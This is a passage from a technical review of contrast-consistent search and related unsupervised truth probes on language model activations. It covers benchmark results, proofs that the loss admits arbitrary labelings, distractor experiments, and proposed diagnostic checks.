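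GPT-2's activations contain information about right and wrong answers in other settings. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained supervised probes on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. Each text contained a question and the full wording of a right or wrong answer. Probes on the smallest GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.80, and probes on models with one billion parameters or more reached 0.91 to 0.97. The label-free measures they tested plateaued between 0.51 and 0.62. The supervised result makes it harder to blame GPT-2's poor performance on RACE on its size alone. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 could have done well on RACE, because judging a short answer is easier than reading an article and working out what "B" refers to.

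The weak-model explanation fits the models with extra training on RACE less well. The project cites 83.2 percent as RoBERTa's published accuracy on RACE, though its own copy may have been a weaker version. With activations from a RoBERTa model trained on RACE, CCS got 26.0 percent and the supervised classifier got 42.0 percent. One plausible reason is that such models learn to compare options in a particular input format, and a text ending in "The correct answer for the question is option A" has a different format.

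Long texts may also have caused problems. DistilBERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, and some RACE articles are close to that length before the question and options are added. If the software cut off the end of a text, it would remove the answer letter and make all four texts in the group identical. The project doesn't document how it handled this.

The DeBERTa results are the best evidence against the loss. On ARC, CCS was at chance while the supervised classifier scored 43.6 percent. On RACE with 5,000 questions, CCS scored 27.6 percent and the supervised classifier 51.2 percent. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that CCS mostly missed. But the separate contrast pairs, which used the original two-answer loss, did no better, so these results don't show that the group loss in particular caused the low accuracy.

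The choice of layer may also matter. Cho and colleagues found that the best layer was between 46 and 75 percent of the way through the larger models, but at the very end of the GPT-2 models. Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default, which would suit GPT-2 but could be a poor choice for other models.

### What other probes recover

Several studies show that activations on multiple-choice questions contain plenty of information about the right option, without which improving CCS would be pointless. However, each of these studies uses labels at some stage.

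*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT), which comes closest to an unsupervised method. LAT starts with a few example questions, each with an answer. For science questions, the prompt asks the model to consider whether the answer is correct and ends with "The probability of the answer being correct is". LAT records the activation at the last token, pairs the examples at random, and finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. For a new question, it scores each option separately along this direction and picks the one with the highest score.

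The table compares LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains the same number of solved examples. The models are three sizes of LLaMA 2. Random guessing gets 20 percent on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and about 25 percent on the others.

| Benchmark | 7B, prompt (%) | 7B, LAT (%) | 13B, prompt (%) | 13B, LAT (%) | 70B, prompt (%) | 70B, LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
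| RACE (high school) | 46.2 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 72.1 |
| ARC, easy | 80.1 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| ARC, challenge | 53.1 | 53.2 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 67.3 | 79.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 45.4 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 60.4 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.8 | 62.6 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 75.1 |

LAT reached 72.1 percent accuracy on RACE with the largest model, twice the best CCS result from the Stanford project. It used only three examples per trial. The accuracies are averages over ten draws of examples, and Zou and colleagues note that a small fraction of draws did much worse because the direction followed some superficial feature.

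LAT computes the direction without labels but uses them to choose the layer and the sign. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues report accuracy both for a layer chosen on separate examples and for the layer that did best on the test. Across three model sizes and three sources of examples, the best-performing layer scored three points higher on average and at most ten points higher (64.2 percent against 54.2). Even with the separately chosen layer, the largest model got 66 to 70 percent, against 29.9 percent when they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

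These results don't test the idea behind multi-option CCS, because LAT doesn't require exactly one option to be true. The LAT experiments also differed from the Stanford project in the model, the prompt and the way they presented the answers. Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with CCS on DeBERTa, using six of the two-answer datasets from the original CCS paper. LAT averaged 82 percent and CCS 69 percent. However, they took the CCS scores from Burns and colleagues, who used different prompts, and LAT read the activation at a word such as "plausible" or "correctness" instead of at the answer. LAT's higher average could therefore be due to its objective, its inputs or both.

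Small models also do well when the input contains the full answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 labelled questions and averaged the difference between the activations for the right answer and those for the wrong ones. Picking the option furthest along this direction got 44.7 percent on the harder ARC questions with a Llama model of one billion parameters, 61.1 with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion, and 66.5 with a Gemma model of two billion. (The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its claim to beat the models' own answers needs caution. The accuracies still show that the information is there.)

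In the same study, Armstrong and colleagues compared right answers with an empty answer instead of with wrong ones. The direction was more consistent from question to question, but its accuracy was only 26 to 35 percent because it mostly detected that an answer was present, not whether it was right.

A letter at the end of the text can also carry information about truth, at least in a more capable model than those in the Stanford project. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on labelled statements such as "The salmon is a fish" and applied them to MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects from school to expert level. Their prompts listed all four options and ended with a letter, much like the texts in a contrast group. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated right from wrong answers better than chance, and usually did better when the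 prompt began with five worked examples. The results were almost the same when three of the five examples were wrong.

The labels came from simple statements, so the probes saw no answers to multiple-choice questions in training. Surprisingly, they generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. But Bao and colleagues kept only the right answer and one wrong answer from each question and scored each text separately, so their results don't measure how often a probe would pick the right option out of four.

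Bao and colleagues also found that truth directions were more consistent in more capable models. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B, but worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. This is some reason to expect CCS to work better on stronger models too.

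*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* trained two supervised probes for full multiple-choice questions, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. The second was even more accurate at its own task, often above 90 percent. CCS could therefore find the model's choice instead of the right answer, because both pick out exactly one option per question and the model's choice may be easier to find.

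### No test on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of a CCS loss computed jointly over several answer options on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest tests of CCS itself, by Canavan and colleagues, use Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and questions with two answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* applied CCS to TruthfulQA, which offers several answers per question, but classified each answer separately as true or false.

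Later work on multiple-choice activations has used labeled data. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), for example, trains a logistic regression at every layer to find where the right option becomes detectable on two knowledge and two reasoning benchmarks. The Stanford project's weak results therefore show little about how the method would perform on current models.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

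An informative experiment would use a recent open-weight model that answers most of the test questions correctly in its output. Testing on RACE would allow a comparison with the Stanford project and LAT, and MMLU would cover more subjects. Shuffling the options would make each letter correct about equally often and prevent a model that has memorised a benchmark from relying on the correct answer's original letter.

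The main comparison should vary the inputs and the loss independently. Each question would appear in three forms: a contrast group ending in letters, a contrast group ending in full answers, and a set of contrast pairs, one for each option. On each set of activations, one would train CRC-TPC, a supervised probe, and CCS, using the group loss for groups and the original pair loss for pairs. The exactly-one loss is also worth testing on the groups. The supervised probe should have the same form as the CCS probe, with one list of weights shared by all the options. Otherwise, the gap between the two probes could come from the supervised probe's extra flexibility.

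The pattern of results would then point to an explanation:

| Supervised, letters | Supervised, full answers | CCS | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The model, or the layers tested |
| Low | High | Low with letters, high with full answers | The letter inputs |
| High | High | Low with both | The loss |

With 2,000 test questions, the standard error of a method's accuracy would be about one percentage point. Testing two methods on the same questions also makes it easier to detect a difference between them. If exactly one of them is right on 20 percent of the questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2 / 2000), or about one point, so a real difference of three points would usually be visible.

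Researchers should fix all settings before looking at the test labels. They could choose the layer and the confidence weight using a small labelled set from a different benchmark, following the same rule for the supervised probe. They should report results for every random start, for the start with the lowest loss, and for several hundred random probes as a baseline.

Another experiment would take much less work. It would test the probe on 4,000 new questions, using the same model (DeBERTa), dataset (RACE) and confidence weight (0.3) as Zancaneli and colleagues. The standard error would be under one percentage point, small enough to tell whether the accuracy is closer to 36 percent or to 28.

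## Checking whether the probe follows truth or some other feature

The CCS loss is low for any confident and consistent way of sorting questions, even if it is unrelated to truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved this for questions with two answers and then observed it in real models.

### Any set of answers can have zero loss

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by copying any rule that assigns "Yes" or "No" to each question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, the rule could be "Yes" if the question contains a digit and "No" otherwise. The probe gives the text with the assigned answer a probability of 1 and the other text 0. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0. The smaller one is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. This probe wrongly answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Yes" to "Is 22+59=237?"

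A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come close to this. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also proved a result for probes with imperfect losses. Given any probe and any list of answers, one can replace both of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p on every question where its answer differs from the list. As with the sign ambiguity, this reverses the answer without changing the consistency term or the symmetric confidence term, but it can be done for each question separately. With 600 training questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and for each list some probe has exactly the same loss as the original.

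Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the constraint. Given these proofs, support for that assumption has to come from which features a language model represents, and how prominently, rather than from the loss.

Farquhar and colleagues consider only two answers, but their argument extends easily to more. Any rule that picks one option per question, such as choosing the shortest, can assign that option a probability of 1 and the others 0. The probabilities then add up to 1 and every −p log p is 0, so the group loss of Zancaneli and colleagues is 0. The exactly-one loss is also 0.

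Swapping an imperfect probe's probabilities between options can change its answer without changing its loss. Suppose a probe gives Paris 0.982 and London, Rome and Madrid 0.018 each. Swapping the values for Paris and Rome makes Rome the answer but leaves the loss at 0.056, because the loss depends on the four probabilities, not on which option has which. With two answers, swapping also leaves the original loss unchanged, even without the symmetric confidence term.

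### What a linear probe can express

These proofs cover probes of any form, but a linear probe can't express every rule. Farquhar and colleagues say they haven't shown that a linear probe can represent the arbitrary rules, or that training would find them.

On the training questions, this restriction is weaker than it sounds because, as Schouten and Bloem note, there are often fewer texts than dimensions. Burns and colleagues' 600 training questions give 1,200 activations, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Centring prevents the probe from answering "Yes" to every question or "No" to every question. If the activations are otherwise linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a linear probe can reproduce any other list of training answers. The same is true for up to about 1,000 four-option questions, where centring only prevents the probe from always picking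 the same letter.

New questions are a harder test, because a rule carries over to them only if the activations encode it. Most of the 2⁶⁰⁰ lists of answers don't carry over. Those that do correspond to properties that the model represents, and truth may be only one of several. Which property training selects depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser. No theorem shows that these lead training to select truth, so researchers have to test whether it does.

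### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran such tests on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with CRC-TPC and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters.

In one experiment, "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest, with the same word in both texts of a pair. On Chinchilla, CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means had all classified the sentiment of the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. CRC-TPC and k-means instead sorted the reviews by the inserted word with high accuracy. CCS results split into two groups depending on the random start, and many probes identified the inserted word 100 percent of the time. The instruction-tuned version of T5 was more resistant, although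 some of its CCS probes picked up the inserted word.

A stated opinion had a similar effect. The new prompts described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review. The three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her verdict was enough to produce a strong effect in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed several repetitions, such as "It's clearly positive".

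In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's view of the text in question. Worked examples showed Alice, who disliked capitalism, naming the topic of short texts correctly except when the topic was a company, where Alice always gave a wrong answer. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means still got the companies right. This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments, and it may not be robust, because *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiment on three other models and found high accuracy throughout.

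Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording can affect the probe's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths. The cluster-norm paper repeated this test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, and reports the accuracies in this table.

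| Method | Plain prompt (%) | Literal instructions (%) | Same instructions, given to a professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CRC-TPC | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so the information about truth was still present with the plain prompt, only less prominent. Without labels, a user couldn't tell that the plain prompt was the worst of the three.

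### How a shared word gets past the consistency term

The banana result is surprising because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detected "Banana" would therefore give both a probability near 1. That violates consistency and gives a symmetric loss of about 1, far higher than the loss of a probe that ignores its input.

The solution is that the probe detects a combination of the inserted word and the answer. Write +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and multiply the two numbers:

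| Inserted word | Answer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | +1 |
| Banana | negative | −1 |
| Shed | positive | −1 |
| Shed | negative | +1 |

The product has opposite signs in the two texts of each pair, so a probe that follows it is perfectly consistent. Such a probe labels every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative. Centring doesn't remove the product, because the product averages zero over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" ones.

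Truth is also a product, in this case of the answer and the review's sentiment, because the text ending in "positive" is true for a good review and false for a bad one. Centring by answer therefore can't remove the other product while keeping truth.

Alice's opinion can work in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues note that their probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's verdict, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

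This explanation requires the model to encode the product along a direction of its own, since a linear probe can't compute it from the word and the answer separately. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that language models do this for many pairs of features, even useless ones. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, ran experiments to refute the claim and ended up supporting it. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical version of this product.)

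The evidence is mixed. In the discussion of Marks's post, one researcher reports over 90 percent accuracy on each of two features, A and B, in another model, but at most 75 percent on their combination, "A or B but not both." The 75 percent result is weak because a linear probe can reach it without any direction for the combination. The probe can compute "A or B" from the separate features, and that matches the combination in three of the four possible cases.

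Contrast groups have the same weakness. A probe could pick A on every question that contains "Banana" and B on every question that contains "Shed". The probe would still pick exactly one option per question, and because its choice varies between questions, centring by position wouldn't remove the pattern.

### Cluster normalisation

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes centring groups of similar questions separately. For each pair, the method averages the "Yes" and "No" activations. The effects of the answer and of truth have opposite signs in the two texts and should largely cancel, while the effect of a shared word remains. The method then clusters the averages and, within each cluster, centres and scales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately.

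If the algorithm separates the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts, centring removes the product of word and answer. Within the "Banana" cluster, this product is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so centring removes it along with the answer word. Truth still varies within the cluster, so it remains.

The table shows accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words (%) | Alice's opinion (%) |
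|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| CRC-TPC | 51 | 68 |
| CRC-TPC with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised probe | 94 | 85 |

These are large gains for CCS, and the method also helped across five other models in the random-words experiment. It had almost no effect on CRC-TPC in the experiment with Alice's opinion, and it made no real difference in the experiment with literal instructions, where there was no inserted feature to remove.

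The method depends on the averaged activations containing no information about the right answer, a limitation stated in the paper. This assumption can fail because a positive review is positive in both texts, so averaging them doesn't cancel its sentiment. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, centring each cluster would remove the truth signal. Extending the method to contrast groups carries a similar risk. If the model has already chosen option B by the end of the list, all four texts may reflect that choice. Centring clusters based on the chosen letter would then remove much of the truth signal.

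Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on maths problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions. It did not appreciably improve CCS or CRC-TPC, possibly because the professor named a different number each time. The questions may therefore not have formed the two neat clusters seen with "Banana" and "Shed".

### More natural distractions on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such failures also occur with more realistic data. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. To test sycophancy, or deference to someone's stated view, they added to the prompt that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

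Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods, which included prompting as well as probes. Less meaningful changes had smaller effects. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, and within two points when one was in the past or future tense. How much a feature distracts a probe seems to depend on how prominent it is to the model, so a probe that withstands strange punctuation might still follow an expert's opinion.

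The fact-checked political statements mentioned earlier come from the LIAR dataset, in which left or right leaning was unrelated to accuracy. The methods found political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every method except the combinations of principal components still detected leaning better than correctness. In a similar test on online comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods detected toxicity at least as well. So a prompt that clearly asks about the right property doesn't guarantee that a probe will find it.

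Unbalanced training sets had less predictable effects, as in the earlier tests with only correct or only incorrect GSM8K solutions. Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on a few labeled statements from an easy, unrelated task, such as "sixty is larger than fifty", reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

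The remaining problem is overconfidence on questions without an objective answer. In the earlier test that mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, every unsupervised method was overconfident about the value judgements, even though some ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8).

That test measures confidence by the share of the variation in scores that comes from the maths, but this share also falls if the two kinds of text have different average scores. CCS seems to have failed partly because it separated maths from politics instead of right from wrong. Either way, users couldn't tell from its scores which questions had an answer.

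Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, find a related problem with supervised true/false probes. These probes often confidently classify statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can neither confirm nor refute. They instead train separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", using labels for all three, and find a distinct signal for "neither" in the activations. A contrast group doesn't allow for "neither" because exactly one of its options is assumed to be true.

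### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions add features other than truth that a probe could use to pick an option. The most obvious is the option's position, since Burns and colleagues had to correct a bias towards one answer in their zero-shot baseline. Centring removes a constant preference for A, but not a preference that varies by topic, such as for A on geography questions and C on history questions.

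A probe might also follow option length, picking out the longest or shortest option. Length can help identify the right answer on some tests, because test writers may add qualifications to make that answer precise. No published study appears to have measured whether CCS probes follow length.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024) provide better evidence that models can use the options alone. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, they gave 12 language models only the answer options for questions from six datasets, including ARC, which Zancaneli and colleagues also used. The models often beat random guessing, and those that did best on the full questions also tended to do best with only the options.

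This doesn't prove that the models ignore the question when they have it. To test that, Balepur and Rudinger built 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers. A model that uses only the options will pick the same one both times and get one of the two questions right.

The models ranked almost the same on these pairs as on the original questions. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. So none of the models owed its rank mainly to clues in the options. The test is less informative about how much all of them relied on such clues, since equal reliance wouldn't change their ranking.

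These experiments measured the models' output, not their activations. But if a model can guess the answer from the options alone, its activations must contain some information that supports the guess. An unsupervised probe could pick up that information instead of the model's judgement of which option answers the question.

### A series of checks

Several simple tests can show whether a probe follows truth or one of these alternatives. The table gives the results expected on four-option questions if each probe follows a single rule perfectly and the rules are unrelated. The professor in the table names an answer by its wording, not its letter.

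| Test | Truth (%) | One fixed letter (%) | Shortest option (%) | Professor's opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same option after reordering | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Same option with only the options left | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Same option for a new question with a different answer | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Agreement with the professor | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Agreement with trusted labels | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

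The easiest first test is to move every option one place down the list, with the last one moving to the top, and rerun the trained probe using the averages from the original training set. A probe that judges content should pick the same wording under its new letter. This test needs no answer key, but it can detect only rules based on position. Breaking the results down by subject is useful because centring may not remove a preference that varies by subject.

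Deleting only the question tests for clues in the options. This shifts all the activations, so the shortened texts need their own averages. If the probe still picks the same option as before 80 percent of the time, it probably depends heavily on the options. Accuracy slightly above 25 percent is less worrying, because some wrong options are implausible whatever the question.

Changing the question is a stronger test than deleting it, because the probe still gets a normal input. The test can use pairs of questions, found as Balepur and Rudinger did, in which the right answer to each question is a wrong option for the other. Finding these pairs requires an answer key for the test questions but not for the training questions.

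The next check is to add a distraction, such as a professor who endorses a randomly chosen option, and measure how often the probe picks the professor's option. This requires no answer key because the researcher knows which option the professor endorsed. Applying the existing probe to the altered questions tests whether an opinion can shift that probe's answers. Training a new probe on the altered questions, as Farquhar and colleagues did, tests whether the training method tends to produce a probe that tracks the opinion instead of the truth. It is sensible to use several kinds of distraction because their effects differed so much on GSM8K.

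Rewording tests whether the probe's answers fit together logically. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (the work of Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal) provides two measures for this. They apply to a statement and its opposite, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". For "The correct answer is Paris", let y and n be the probe's probabilities for the texts ending in "Yes" and "No". Let y′ and n′ be those for "The correct answer is not Paris". Accepting a statement should be equivalent to rejecting its opposite, so y should equal n′ and n should equal y′. The measures are

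polar consistency = ½[(y − n′)² + (n − y′)²] × sign(y − y′) × sign(n′ − n)

contradiction index = y·y′ + n·n′

Polar consistency should be close to 0. It is negative if the probe favours one statement when the text ends in "Yes" and the other when it ends in "No". The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows of this table use example values from the paper.

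| y | n | y′ | n′ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both measures are necessary, because a completely undecided probe has a perfect polar consistency score of 0. Neither can detect a probe with the wrong sign, so the probes in the first two rows score almost equally well even though they give opposite answers.

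Sadiekh and colleagues tested the measures on pairs of harmful and harmless statements, using 16 language models. For the larger models, results were similar whether the two statements were direct negations or freely worded opposites, with average differences of 0.03 for polar consistency and 0.07 for the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed these measures by 0.27 and 0.32, so the probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word.

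However, in the layers where probes separated harmful from harmless statements with at least 75 percent accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, closer to the 0.5 of an uncertain probe than to the 0.17 of a clear one. Probes can evidently sort statements fairly well without giving coherent probabilities. Nobody seems to have applied these measures to multiple-choice questions, which would require "is" and "is not" statements for each option.

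A probe can pass every check that doesn't use an answer key and still not follow truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people and groups write. Each set of beliefs can be as coherent as the truth, and reordering the options or rewording the question doesn't change it. For example, a probe might follow the option that most people would choose instead of the true one.

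Trusted labels are the only check here that can expose such a rule, and they work best on questions where the rule and the truth give different answers. To test whether the probe follows popular misconceptions, one could use 20 four-option questions to which most people give the same wrong answer. A probe that follows popular opinion would get almost none right, and one that guesses at random would get ten or more right only about 1 percent of the time, so even this small set can be informative.

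On questions too hard for people to label, Canavan and colleagues warn, such failures could remain silent.
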